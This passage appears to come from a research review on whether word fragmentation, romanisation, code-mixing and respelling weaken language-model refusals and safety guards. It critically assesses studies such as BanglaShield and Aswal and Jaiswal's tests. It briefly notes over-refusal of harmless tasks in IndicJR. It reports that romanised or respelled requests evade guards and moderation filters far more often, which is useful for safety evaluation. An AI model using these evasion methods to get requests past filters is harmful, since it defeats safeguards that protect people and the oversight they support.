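If a model represents the whole and split spellings of a word in nearly the same way, a refusal learned for one will carry over to the other without further examples. Splitting the word weakens the refusal only when the two representations differ enough for the refusal to depend on which one is present. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) diagnose such a case in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. The refusal signal they measured comes mainly from safety training, and the public safety-training datasets they searched contain no deliberately fragmented requests.

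Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) test the general idea more cleanly in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, though on a task unrelated to safety. They fine-tuned a pre-trained Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters inside words. When they trained it on ordinary splits and tested it on random ones, accuracy fell by 29.8%. Training it on varied splits kept accuracy almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Both versions started from the same pre-trained model, so the brittleness depended on the fine-tuning data.

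Ghosh and Jyothi got a less encouraging result. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with up to thirty different cuts of each, and tested it in 27 languages. In the best version, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% under random cuts and from 78.3% to 81.8% under normal cuts. The gap did not narrow, so the model had become better at science questions but no less sensitive to how they were cut. The toy's complete recovery after retraining is therefore a best case, and Steger and colleagues may have come close to it because they trained and tested on the same kind of task in the same language.

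Fine-tuning on ordinary text does not always make a model more brittle, and can improve its answers to questions split in unfamiliar ways. *Broken Tokens?* compared models before and after instruction tuning. Given a question split into single characters, models with only pre-training produced garbled replies full of doubled letters, although some replies showed that the model had understood the question. The researchers suggest that these models took the strange splits for misspellings and imitated them. After instruction tuning, the replies were fluent. Refusal might be different. Ghosh and Jyothi recount a 2025 result, shown only for English, in which models kept much of a text's meaning under non-standard segmentations while their safety behaviour weakened. Since the characters stayed the same, this is good evidence that the split alone can matter, but the segmentations were chosen to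 cause failure, and a tokeniser would not produce them from typed text.

The mismatch argument also does not depend on splitting, since a scarcity of safety examples could cause a miss even when the word is a single token. It is hard to separate the effects of splitting and scarcity by comparing languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, using six models and 38 languages. They measured how often each model preferred a fixed reply that agreed with the user to one that disagreed or declined. For Mistral 7B, the rate was 28.0% in well-resourced languages and 57.2% in five languages almost absent from instruction-tuning data, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Fertility correlated strongly with the rate in Mistral and Qwen, and Shah and colleagues suggest that models associate safety concepts only weakly with words split into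 many tokens.

Shah and colleagues call their evidence causal, but it is not. Their best case is Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. It agreed no more often in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, than in the well-resourced one. But Sarvam-M has more training data for Indian languages as well as a suitable tokeniser, and they say elsewhere that training coverage is the variable that matters. Their fertility figures also count tokens between spaces, which inflates the count for unspaced Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the languages where the models did worst. The increase in agreement was also about as large on neutral topics as on dangerous ones (18.2 and 19.8 percentage points for Qwen 2.5). If fragmentation worked by breaking up harmful words, the increase should have been noticeably larger on dangerous topics.

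### When the filter and the model have different tokenisers

A separate guard can also miss a word because its tokeniser cuts the request differently from the guarded model's. *TokSuite* has a harmless example. A misplaced space in the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı*, "day count", produces these tokens:

| Tokeniser | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | gün, s, ay, ısı |
| Llama 3.2 | gü, ns, ay, ısı |

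Multilingual BERT's tokeniser preserves *gün*, "day", while Llama's preserves neither word. Both also produce *ay*, which happens to mean "moon" in Turkish. Mentions of days would be easier to detect for a filter using multilingual BERT's tokeniser than for one using Llama's, even though the user typed the same thing.

A model can understand a word that its guard misses if the model receives the word in familiar pieces and the guard does not, which resolves the earlier difficulty about rebuilding. The reverse case does not harm safety, because the guard is then better able to recognise the word. This explanation does not apply to a guard that developers have fine-tuned from the guarded model itself with the vocabulary unchanged, because the two then split every word in the same way. If such a guard misses a request that the model understands, the cause must be training or some other difference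 between them.

Tokenisers can also change characters before splitting the text. XGLM's tokeniser, built for a multilingual model from Meta, converts decorative Unicode letters into plain ones. On text in such letters, *TokSuite*'s model with this tokeniser lost 11% of its accuracy, compared with an average loss of 53%. If a guard and a model differ in this respect, they process different letters, and comparing their token counts alone would not reveal that.

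### BPE, WordPiece and Unigram

The tokenisation algorithm may also affect whether a split word gets past a filter. The Hacker News (2025) reports on a red-teaming study in which small alterations that left the text understandable got past classifiers built on BPE or WordPiece, but not those built on Unigram. A plausible reason is that BPE and WordPiece split text one step at a time, so an early difference can affect everything after it, whereas Unigram scores complete segmentations and selects the most probable. That gives Unigram a better chance of keeping a familiar word intact when the text around it changes.

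*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) supports the same conclusion with evidence from outside safety. In tests on Telugu, a South Indian language with long, heavily inflected words, plain Unigram performed best overall, and plain BPE with a large vocabulary did worse than the alternatives at classifying text.

Neither result shows that Unigram is safer in general. Existing classifiers with different tokenisers usually come from different model families, with different pre-training data, so the red-teaming comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. *TokSuite* controls for this, and there the advantage disappears. XGLM's tokeniser, which uses Unigram, had an average loss of 22%, slightly better than the 24% for Multilingual BERT's WordPiece, but that lead came entirely from decorative letters, which XGLM's tokeniser converts before Unigram runs. Without that category,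 the averages are about 23% for XGLM and 20% for Multilingual BERT. A developer choosing a guard would do better to test the particular model than to rely on which algorithm its tokeniser uses.

### Heavy splitting is also visible

A split that hides a word can also make the whole message easier to detect. *Broken-Token* (2025) notes that filters often miss requests written in ciphers or other encodings that the guarded model can still interpret. BPE cuts such text into many short tokens, so the paper proposes detecting it by counting characters per token.

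The number of letters per token is a useful signal only when compared with a suitable baseline. Ordinary Nepali has far fewer letters per token than English under Llama 3's tokeniser, so a threshold chosen on English text could block harmless Nepali messages. A single respelled word would also hardly change the average for a long message.

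## What happens when the same request is written in another form

If fragmentation hides harmful words from filters, a filter should miss more requests when they are rewritten in a form that its tokeniser splits in unfamiliar ways. A fair test needs the same requests in every form, because otherwise differences between the requests could explain the results. Hassan and Hossain's benchmark, BanglaVeilGuard, covers six forms of Bangla, but Kabir and colleagues list it as lacking identical prompts across them. Their own benchmark, BanglaShield, has every prompt in all three of the forms it covers.

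### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues took 10,245 prompts from six public datasets and used fixed rules to convert the datasets' own labels into four levels. Safe prompts ask for nothing harmful. Offensive prompts are insulting or discriminatory but don't ask for harmful help. Harmful prompts ask for help that carries low or medium risk, and Severe prompts ask for high-risk help. The test set has 2,049 prompts, of which 1,351 are unsafe, meaning Offensive, Harmful or Severe.

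The original requests are in Bangla script. A translation model, prompted to change only the script, romanised them, and the average length stayed at 23.6 words. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations and left the rest in Bangla script. These replacements often broke the grammar. Nobody checked either version by hand, and the romanised spelling is probably more uniform than in real messages because one model produced all of it.

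Six general language models and three guard models then classified every prompt. The table gives their miss rates, the percentage of unsafe prompts they labelled safe.

| Classifier | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
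| TigerLLM (specialised in Bangla) | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| *Mean of the six language models* | *47.0* | *49.1* | *63.4* |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |

Romanisation raised the miss rate of all six language models. The increase was less than two points for Gemma 4 but nearly 39 for Command A+. Code-mixing had much less effect.

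Average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual labels change. When only the form of the prompts changed, the language models gave a different label for 9% to 31% of them. Romanisation turned 3.1% of Gemma 4's labels from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, so its average accuracy hardly changed.

The miss rates also overstate the danger, because they include Offensive prompts. In a second part of the benchmark, the language models answer the unsafe prompts instead of labelling them, and there Kabir and colleagues treat a useful answer as the correct response to an Offensive prompt. A filter that lets such a prompt through has therefore made an error by the first standard and done the right thing by the second. The Severe prompts give a cleaner measure of the guards:

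| Guard | Severe prompts missed, Bangla script | Severe prompts missed, romanised | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Safe prompts flagged, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 36.5% | 36.9% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 16.2% | 44.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 16.4% | 51.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

PolyGuard's misses nearly tripled and IndicGuard's more than tripled. Llama Guard 3's overall miss rate fell, but it caught no more of the Severe prompts than before and flagged a fifth of the safe prompts.

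A rough measure of how well a guard tells unsafe prompts from safe ones is the percentage of unsafe prompts it flags minus the percentage of safe prompts it flags. When the Bangla prompts were romanised, this difference fell from 42 to 28 points for Llama Guard 3, from 65 to 34 for PolyGuard and from 59 to 32 for IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 erred more towards blocking prompts after romanisation, while the other two erred more towards letting them through.

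The false alarm rates may not apply to other kinds of safe prompts, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are negative product reviews that templates turned into questions for customer service. A guard that lets these through might still block a harmless question about medicines or crime.

### Fewer tokens and more misses

PolyGuard's misses rose even though romanisation probably reduced its token count. Kabir and colleagues do not say which Qwen model PolyGuard uses, but its seven billion parameters are consistent with Qwen2.5, whose tokeniser needs far fewer tokens for romanised Bengali than for Bengali script. IndicGuard runs on Gemma 3, which has a different tokeniser, and its misses rose by about as much.

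Llama Guard 3 had the highest miss rate of the three guards in Bangla script, and its miss rate fell when the prompts were changed to Latin letters. It is built on Llama 3, whose tokeniser splits Bengali heavily and handles Latin letters much better, so less splitting could explain the fall. However, the guard seems to have become more likely to flag text in general, rather than better at recognising harmful words. In Latin letters it caught no more of the Severe prompts, and it flagged twenty times as many safe ones.

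The code-mixed prompts also test whether the number of pieces a prompt is split into matters. Tokenisers usually keep common English words whole, so if it does, prompts with English words mixed in should be easier to classify than those with Hindi or Urdu words. Kabir and colleagues scored the language models with macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the four labels. Compared with the same prompts in Bangla script, the score fell by 2.6 points with English words, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu. Replacing more of the words did not lower the score further. This evidence is weak, because the program chose words at random and may have missed the harmful ones, and because the broken grammar alone could have lowered the score.

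Unfamiliar splits could still be the cause, since a short token sequence can be unfamiliar too. BanglaShield reports no token counts, so its results show that the written form matters but not how. Kabir and colleagues released every prompt and model output, so an evaluator could test this directly. They could run each guard's tokeniser on the prompts that the guard caught in Bangla script but missed in Latin letters, and compare them with the prompts it caught in both. If fragmentation is responsible, the harmful words in the first group should have rarer token sequences.

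### When the model does not understand either

The account's third premise is that the guarded model still understands a request that the filter has missed. The results in the second part of BanglaShield can be used to check this for each model. The six language models answered the unsafe prompts, and two other models judged the answers, with a third to settle disagreements. The table gives the share of Harmful and Severe prompts that each model complied with, first with no filter and then with IndicGuard screening the prompts. The last column gives the share of Offensive prompts that the model handled appropriately, which usually requires understanding them. Each cell gives the figure for Bangla script, then the figure for romanised text.

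| Model | Complied, no filter | Complied, behind IndicGuard | Handled Offensive prompts well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% → 40.5% | 17.5% → 27.2% | 81.5% → 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% → 41.1% | 16.5% → 27.6% | 80.3% → 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% → 53.0% | 17.4% → 33.8% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% → 29.6% | 14.7% → 20.7% | 76.4% → 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% → 17.8% | 16.8% → 10.6% | 71.0% → 25.2% |
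| TigerLLM | 39.8% → 21.9% | 16.2% → 15.6% | 75.8% → 32.8% |

Without a filter, romanisation slightly reduced average compliance, from 35.8% to 34.0%. Four models complied more often with romanised requests, but two, Command A+ and TigerLLM, complied much less, probably because they failed to understand romanised Bangla rather than because they were being careful. The average alone could therefore lead an evaluator to underestimate the danger of romanised requests.

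The third premise holds reasonably well for the other four models. They handled romanised Offensive prompts about as well as before, so they evidently understood most of the text, and they complied with more of the dangerous requests. The guard's misses mattered most for these models. Behind IndicGuard, GPT-4.1 mini complied with almost twice as many romanised requests as requests in Bangla script. In one of the paper's examples, the model refused to write misinformation about a political candidate when the request was in Bangla script but wrote it when the same request was romanised.

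The exact percentages are less reliable than this pattern. The two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in only 48.2% of cases, largely because they treated partial answers differently, so the third judge decided many of the cases.

### Refusing a harmless task

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that attacks succeeded less often when the text was romanised, which seems to conflict with the findings above. The average success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanised text and 0.488 in a mixture of the two. Romanisation lowered the rate in every language, by between 0.23 (Tamil) and 0.43 (Urdu).

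In this part of the study, however, an attack counts as a "success" if the model says it will comply, even though the task is harmless. Each prompt places a task based on Wikipedia text inside instructions of the kind that attackers use to put pressure on a model. The model has to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and state whether it will comply, refuse or abstain. Because the task is harmless, a refusal protects nobody and may simply be over-refusal.

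Much of the refusing seems to come from the reply format. On harmless tasks with no attack wording, GPT-4o refused 65% of the time when it had to reply in JSON and never when it could answer freely. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri let the models answer the attack-style prompts freely, nearly all the models complied almost every time. They compared the written forms only in JSON, so the fall from 0.755 to 0.416 may not carry over to ordinary conversation. They also did not test whether the models understood the romanised tasks. A model might choose "refuse" or "abstain" because it cannot understand a task, which would improve its score.

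The Indian model Sarvam 1 has a success rate of 0.96 and an abstention rate of 0.85, which cannot both be shares of the same set of prompts. Comparing models is risky because their rates may leave out different numbers of replies.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect of romanisation partly to tokenisation, citing correlations of about 0.3 between the change in success and the changes in the share of Latin letters and in bytes per character. Both of these measures describe the script, because romanising a text raises its share of Latin letters and lowers its bytes per character whichever tokeniser the model has. Tokens per character, which does depend on the tokeniser, had a correlation of only 0.09, corresponding to less than 1% of the variation. The stronger correlations also have an unexpected sign, since success fell less where the share of Latin letters rose most.

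The difference between languages is also hard to explain by token counts. On most of the tokenisers that Arimbur and colleagues compared, romanisation saves more tokens in Tamil than in Urdu, yet success fell almost twice as far in Urdu.

### Safety that comes from confusion

Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, measured understanding directly. They told five models that somebody had called the user a certain name and asked what it meant. The names were 53 Bangla insults and their closest English equivalents. Human annotators recorded whether each answer explained the insult correctly and whether it repeated the word, which the researchers treat as a failure of containment. These are the results for all five models together:

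| Form of the insult | Explained correctly | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Romanised Bangla | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Bangla with altered spacing | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| English with altered spacing | 87.5% | 45.3% |

Altered spacing cut the repetition of Bangla insults by 24 points, but the models also explained fewer of the insults correctly. After reading the answers, Habib and colleagues concluded that the spacing had disrupted the tokenisation and that many answers were confused or broke off before the model produced the insult. They call this drop in repetition, which would look like progress in safety scores, a "containment mirage". Romanisation also made the models slightly worse at explaining the insults, but it made them slightly more likely to repeat them.

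Confusion can explain only part of the fall in repetition, though. In Bangla, correct explanations fell by 13 points and repetition by 24, so even if every extra misunderstanding had prevented a repetition, about half of the fall would remain unexplained. The mismatch is much larger in English, where correct explanations fell by 9 points and repetition by nearly 48. Some models may have understood the insult but referred to it without writing it out, or written it in a way that the annotators did not count. The study also does not report token counts that would link particular answers to particular splits.

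Repeating a word when asked what it means is at most a mild failure. The results are more useful as a warning about measurement. When a filter or model appears safer with an unusual written form, evaluators should check that it can answer harmless questions in the same form.

One model in the study understood romanised insults much better than those in Bangla script, with little change in the token count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained 79.2% of the insults correctly in Bangla script and 96.2% when they were romanised, while the average for the other four models fell from 91.5% to 80.7%. Its tokeniser is an extended version of GPT-4o's, which uses almost the same number of tokens for romanised and native Bangla. Habib and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained more Bangla in Latin letters, which would explain the improvement without a difference in token count.

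### What romanisation throws away

Changing the script can also remove information before the text reaches a tokeniser. Bangla script distinguishes long and short vowels and has three letters that people usually romanise as "s". Everyday romanisation drops these distinctions, so different words can end up with the same spelling. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this is why models sometimes answered a different question from the one in the prompt. A tokeniser that kept every romanised word whole would not restore the lost distinctions.

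Human readers usually recover the right word from its context, and a trained filter can apparently do the same. The classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms missed 0.4% of the romanised unsafe prompts. It was trained on data from the same six datasets and romanisation model as the test prompts, so it would probably do worse on real messages. Still, its result shows that these romanised prompts contain enough information for a filter to recognise nearly all the unsafe ones, and that the existing guards failed to use it.

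### Script or language coverage

Several researchers have concluded that the script itself matters. *Minionese*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests 18 languages in translation, code-mixing, transliteration and "translationese", the stilted style of translated text. It reports that a language's vulnerability to transliteration depends on its script. It also divides the languages into four groups, ranked by how much data they have, and reports a sharp change in safety between the second and third groups.

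But we would expect a script effect whether the cause was fragmentation or too few safety training examples in that script.

In a study of how readily models agree with users, Shah and colleagues tried to separate the effect of script from that of the amount of training data. They first predicted each language's rate of agreement from its resource group alone, then added its script and language family. With these added, the predictions explained 17.5 to 31.2 percentage points more of the variation, depending on the language model. Adding variables never lowers the share explained, and with only 38 languages and many scripts and families, some of the gain would have appeared by chance. The scripts that went with more agreement, such as those of Khmer, Lao and Burmese, also belong to the languages with the least training data.

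In the study, languages written in Devanagari had lower rates of agreement than the statistical model would otherwise predict. Yet Qwen2.5, one of the models tested, splits Hindi in Devanagari far more than English. Heavy splitting does not have to weaken a model's safety behaviour if the model has had enough training on the script.

### A model that separates the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a method from educational testing to divide safety failures into parts. Examiners use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. Here the language model is the student, each prompt is a question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

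*p* = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the function that turned a total into a probability in the earlier toy classifier. The symbols stand for the following:

- θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for one language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English.
- γ is the general difficulty of the language.
- τ is any difficulty that remains for this prompt in this language.
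- α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose that θ is 1, β is −1, α is 1 and δ is 0. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the total is 2 and the probability of a safe response is 0.88. If another language has a γ of 0.5 and the prompt has a τ of 0.5 in that language, the total falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. An ordinary failure rate would show only a rise from 12% to 27%. In this model, half of the drop in the total comes from the language and half from the particular prompt.

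The distinction helps to judge the fragmentation account. If a tokeniser hides certain harmful words, the damage should appear mainly in τ, because it would affect only the prompts that contain those words. Poor safety training in a whole language would appear mainly in γ or δ.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial language models. The prompts were the 315 unsafe requests in MultiJail, each in ten languages. τ was larger than the general effect of the language for 44% of prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, which include Arabic, Bengali, Thai and Korean.

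Javanese and Swahili both use Latin letters in this dataset, so the largest prompt-specific gaps appeared in languages whose letters take one byte each, not in Bengali or Thai, whose letters take three. This is good evidence against an explanation based on bytes or on non-Latin scripts as such. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on unfamiliar splits, because a tokeniser trained mostly on English might cut Javanese words into misleading pieces. Zhang and colleagues did not compare τ with how the words were split, so their results leave that possibility open.

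### Translation and register

Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it mattered more in extreme cases. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found six serious mistranslations among the prompts with the highest τ, including one that had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A model that explains how to warm a car has answered a harmless question, but a benchmark that expects a refusal may count the answer as a failure. Such an error makes the model look less safe than it is, which is the reverse of the mirage in the Bangla study.

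Some well-translated prompts also had a high τ. The native speakers examined 30 of these and found cultural or conceptual differences in 12. A few referred to things foreign to speakers of the language, and others sounded less threatening or less specific than in English. The sample is small, but such differences could weaken a filter's response even if its tokeniser kept every word whole.

Register, the level of formality or the social setting of the language, can have a similar effect. One of BanglaShield's sources, BanglaSafe, is based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports and contains formal, colloquial and institutional wording. The language models chose the correct label out of four for only 9.0% of its prompts in Bangla script and 6.8% when they were romanised. They responded appropriately to 53.9% in Bangla script and 53.1% when romanised. With prompts from MultiJail, which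 are translated from English, romanisation reduced appropriate responses from 83.3% to 64.0%. Romanisation made less difference to the BanglaSafe prompts because the models already handled them badly in Bangla script. The failure therefore does not depend on an unusual spelling or script, although BanglaSafe contributes only 108 test prompts.

Habib and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked models to rate how offensive Bangla expressions, all written in Bangla script, were from 1 to 5. The models gave scores of 4 or more to some mild slang that native speakers rated 1, often because it contained a crude anatomical word. They gave about 3 to some graphic threats that native speakers rated 5. The models seem to have reacted to particular words and missed harm that came from the sentence as a whole. Neither error requires a word to be split in an unfamiliar way.

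### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, contrary to the usual assumption that safety is strongest in English and weaker in languages with less data. The pattern was clearest in xAI's Grok models, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

The number 22 overstates how common the reversal is. A configuration is a model at a particular randomness setting, and the 61 configurations come from only 16 models, each counted up to four times. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two Claude configurations. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was about 3%, so the differences between languages cannot be large in absolute terms for that model. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations showed the reversal, but eight of them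 were GPT configurations that had not shown it before, and eight Grok configurations no longer did.

Failure to understand the prompts does not explain Grok's result. Zhang and colleagues used another model to look for signs of it, and found them in only 2.2% of responses. After they corrected for this, Grok's failure rate was still six to nine points higher in English than in any of the low-resource languages. They have no explanation of the mechanism, though they suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

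Fragmentation can explain why a model that refuses reliably in English refuses less in Bengali. It doesn't explain why Grok refuses more in Bengali, where its tokeniser probably splits words into more pieces. Some other factor must outweigh any harm from the splitting.

### Arabic script

The evidence from Arabic script is thinner than that from Bangla. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Arabic was among the seven languages with the smaller prompt-specific gaps. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tests, Urdu, which uses a form of Arabic script, showed the largest change when romanised, but this was on harmless tasks and the change was towards more refusal.

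Arabic speakers also write informally in Latin letters, often using numerals for sounds that English lacks. Zhang and colleagues compared Arabic with other languages but not with its own romanised form, so their study cannot show whether a guard that catches a request in Arabic script would also catch it in Latin letters. Token counts are little help in predicting this, because Qwen2.5's tokeniser splits Arabic much less than Bengali, which leaves romanisation far fewer tokens to save. If romanisation reduced guards' accuracy as much in Arabic as it does in Bengali, it would be hard to attribute the loss to a change in the number of tokens.

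## Testing the explanation one change at a time

Progressive transformation separates the changes that happen together when somebody rewrites a request in another form. The evaluator produces a series of versions of each request, each with one controlled change from the last. If a filter misses many more requests at one step than at the step before, something that changed at that step is responsible.

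In practice, every step changes more than one thing. Here is a series for the earlier sentence about the market:

| Step | Sentence | What changes besides the token count |
|---|---|---|
| English | I will go to the market tomorrow | |
| Translation | আমি কাল বাজারে যাব | Language, script, word order, connotations, amount of safety training |
| Romanisation | ami kal bajare jabo | Letters, loss of some sound distinctions, no fixed spelling |
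| Code-mixing | ami kal market e jabo | The word for "market" is English again, in a sentence of two languages |
| Respelling | ami kal markit e jabo | The spelling of one word, its tone and perhaps its clarity |

The token count doesn't rise steadily along the series. With a tokeniser like Qwen2.5's, romanisation lowers the count, and code-mixing brings back an English word that the tokeniser probably keeps whole. If fragmentation hides harmful words from a filter, the filter should find them more easily after code-mixing and less easily after respelling.

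Translation is the hardest step to control. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) compares the labels that five language models gave to the same texts in Urdu and in English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed. But the models also gave different labels to two English translations of the same text, made by different systems, 13.6% to 23.2% of the time.

Evaluators can limit what else changes at each step. Hassan and Hossain kept a request's original label after rewriting it only if the rewrite preserved the intent. When they mixed English into Bangla, they replaced only nouns and left the verbs and sentence structure unchanged.

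### From English to code-mixed to respelled

Aswal and Jaiswal ran a three-stage version of this test, reported most fully in the April 2026 revision of their paper. They took 460 harmful requests from three English datasets, 20 from each of 23 categories, and phrased them as hypothetical scenarios. For the second stage, they rewrote much of each request in romanised Hindi but left key words in English. For the third, they respelled sensitive words by sound, which changed about 11% of each request on average.

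Four models answered every request at six randomness settings, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. These are the results without jailbreak templates, which are ready-made instructions that attackers wrap around a request:

| Model | Harmful answers: English | Code-mixed | Respelled | Relevance: English | Code-mixed | Respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
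| Llama 3 8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

All four models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between stages is more useful. It reflects the models' own trained refusal, since no separate filter screened the requests.

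The relevance score is meant to check the third premise of the fragmentation account, that the model still understands the request. The judge compared each answer with the English version of the request and marked it relevant, irrelevant or a refusal. The score is

relevance = relevant answers ÷ (relevant answers + irrelevant answers).

If a model refuses 40 times out of 100 and gives 57 relevant answers and 3 irrelevant ones, its relevance is 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95. Aswal and Jaiswal calculate this for each request and then average the results.

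GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 clearly understood nearly all the respelled requests they answered. The score leaves out refusals, so it cannot show whether they understood the requests they refused. About a third of Gemma's answers to respelled requests were irrelevant. The judge scored harm and relevance separately, so some of the answers it counted as harmful may not have addressed the request.

### Where the rise happens

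About half of the rise in harmful answers for Llama 3, and a little over a third for GPT-4o-mini, came at the code-mixing step. In Aswal and Jaiswal's examples, the sensitive words still had their standard English spelling at that step, so the tokeniser would have split them much as before. Fragmentation of those words therefore can't explain this part of the rise, though a shortage of safety training in romanised Hindi could.

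The rest of the rise came when the sensitive words were respelled, as the fragmentation account predicts. But the rate fell at that step in the other two models, from 0.65 to 0.55 for Gemma and from 0.74 to 0.68 for Mistral. Gemma's 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for its fall.

A defender of the account could reasonably reply that the fall in relevance suggests respelling confused both models, and that Mistral already gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the English requests, so its refusals had little room to fall. This may well be right, but it weakens the prediction, because respelling could then raise or lower the rate of harmful answers depending on how well the model reads it. Testing the account would first require an independent measure of comprehension. Aswal and Jaiswal describe the weakness as architectural, partly because the rate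 rose between the English and respelled stages in all four models, although Mistral's rose only from 0.676 to 0.680.

The respelling step also changed more than spelling. In one published example, it replaced the ordinary English words "use" and "purpose" and one sensitive word with Hindi equivalents, so the third version of that request contained more Hindi than the second. The experiment also had no stage with respelled words in an otherwise English request, so we can't tell whether respelling works alone or only in combination with Hindi. Without token counts for each stage, we also can't check whether the requests with the most finely split words produced the most harmful answers.

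Aswal and Jaiswal tested 20 combinations of model and template, counting "no template" as an option. Code-mixing significantly raised the rate of harmful answers in nine of them, and respelling did so in two, both without a template. Some templates had already pushed the rates close to 0 or 1, which left little room for either change to affect them.

Wording also affects the rate of harmful answers. In a separate comparison, the researchers mixed ten languages within each request and tested direct questions against hypothetical scenarios. The hypothetical phrasing raised the rate by 11 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase was 13 points, close to the 14 from code-mixing in the main experiment. An evaluator who changes the phrasing and the script together could easily mistake one effect for the other.

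### The moderation service

Aswal and Jaiswal also ran the requests through OpenAI's moderation service, a separate filter. It flagged about 61% of the 460 English requests (roughly 280) and 7.39% of the respelled versions (roughly 34).

This is a very large fall, but the researchers give no figure for the code-mixed set, so all of it could have happened when most of the sentence became romanised Hindi, before any respelling. Results for two of the guards that Kabir and colleagues tested suggest this is possible. The researchers also don't report how often the moderation service flagged harmless requests in each form, so we don't know whether it became worse at recognising harm or just less likely to flag anything.

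They did prepare harmless counterparts for a different filter, one based on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Average perplexity rose from 23 to 420 for the harmful requests and from 26 to 440 for the harmless ones, so it could be used to detect the unusual writing but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In an image-generation test of 110 requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image itself refused 34 in English, 27 when code-mixed and 23 when respelled. The content filter behind it blocked 39, 58 and 53, respectively. Aswal and Jaiswal describe this filter as processing the model's output, and the spelling of a request makes no difference to what a finished picture shows. The filter probably blocked more of the code-mixed and respelled requests because the model let more of them through.

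### Controls in English

Li and colleagues (July 2026) used only English, which removes translation and romanisation from the comparison. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal before it produces a word. A model scores every possible first token, and the researchers subtracted the highest score for a compliant opening ("Sure") from the highest score for a refusing one ("Sorry"). A positive result means the model leans towards refusing. The three models they report averaged between 9.0 and 15.7 on unaltered harmful requests.

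The researchers used one control to test whether extra tokens alone are enough to weaken refusal. On Qwen3 4B, they tried eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to the important words without splitting them. These changes moved the refusal score by 0.48 on average. Inserted spaces, which split the words, moved it by 1.07, or 2.2 times as much.

This supports the fragmentation account only modestly. Almost half of the effect remained without any split. Both averages are small compared with typical refusal scores, and since they ignore direction, some of the movement may have been towards refusal. The inserted spaces also made the spelling odd, as in "mar ket", so the control distinguishes the effect of splitting from that of extra tokens, but not from that of unusual spelling.

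A second control tests whether it matters which word changes. Li and colleagues altered either a safety-related word or a neutral one, one word at a time, in 200 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one altered version avoided a refusal. A response counted as a refusal if it contained refusal phrases.

| Model | One attempt: safety word | One attempt: neutral word | 200 attempts: safety word | 200 attempts: neutral word |
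|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 34.1 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.9 | 6.3 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.1 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
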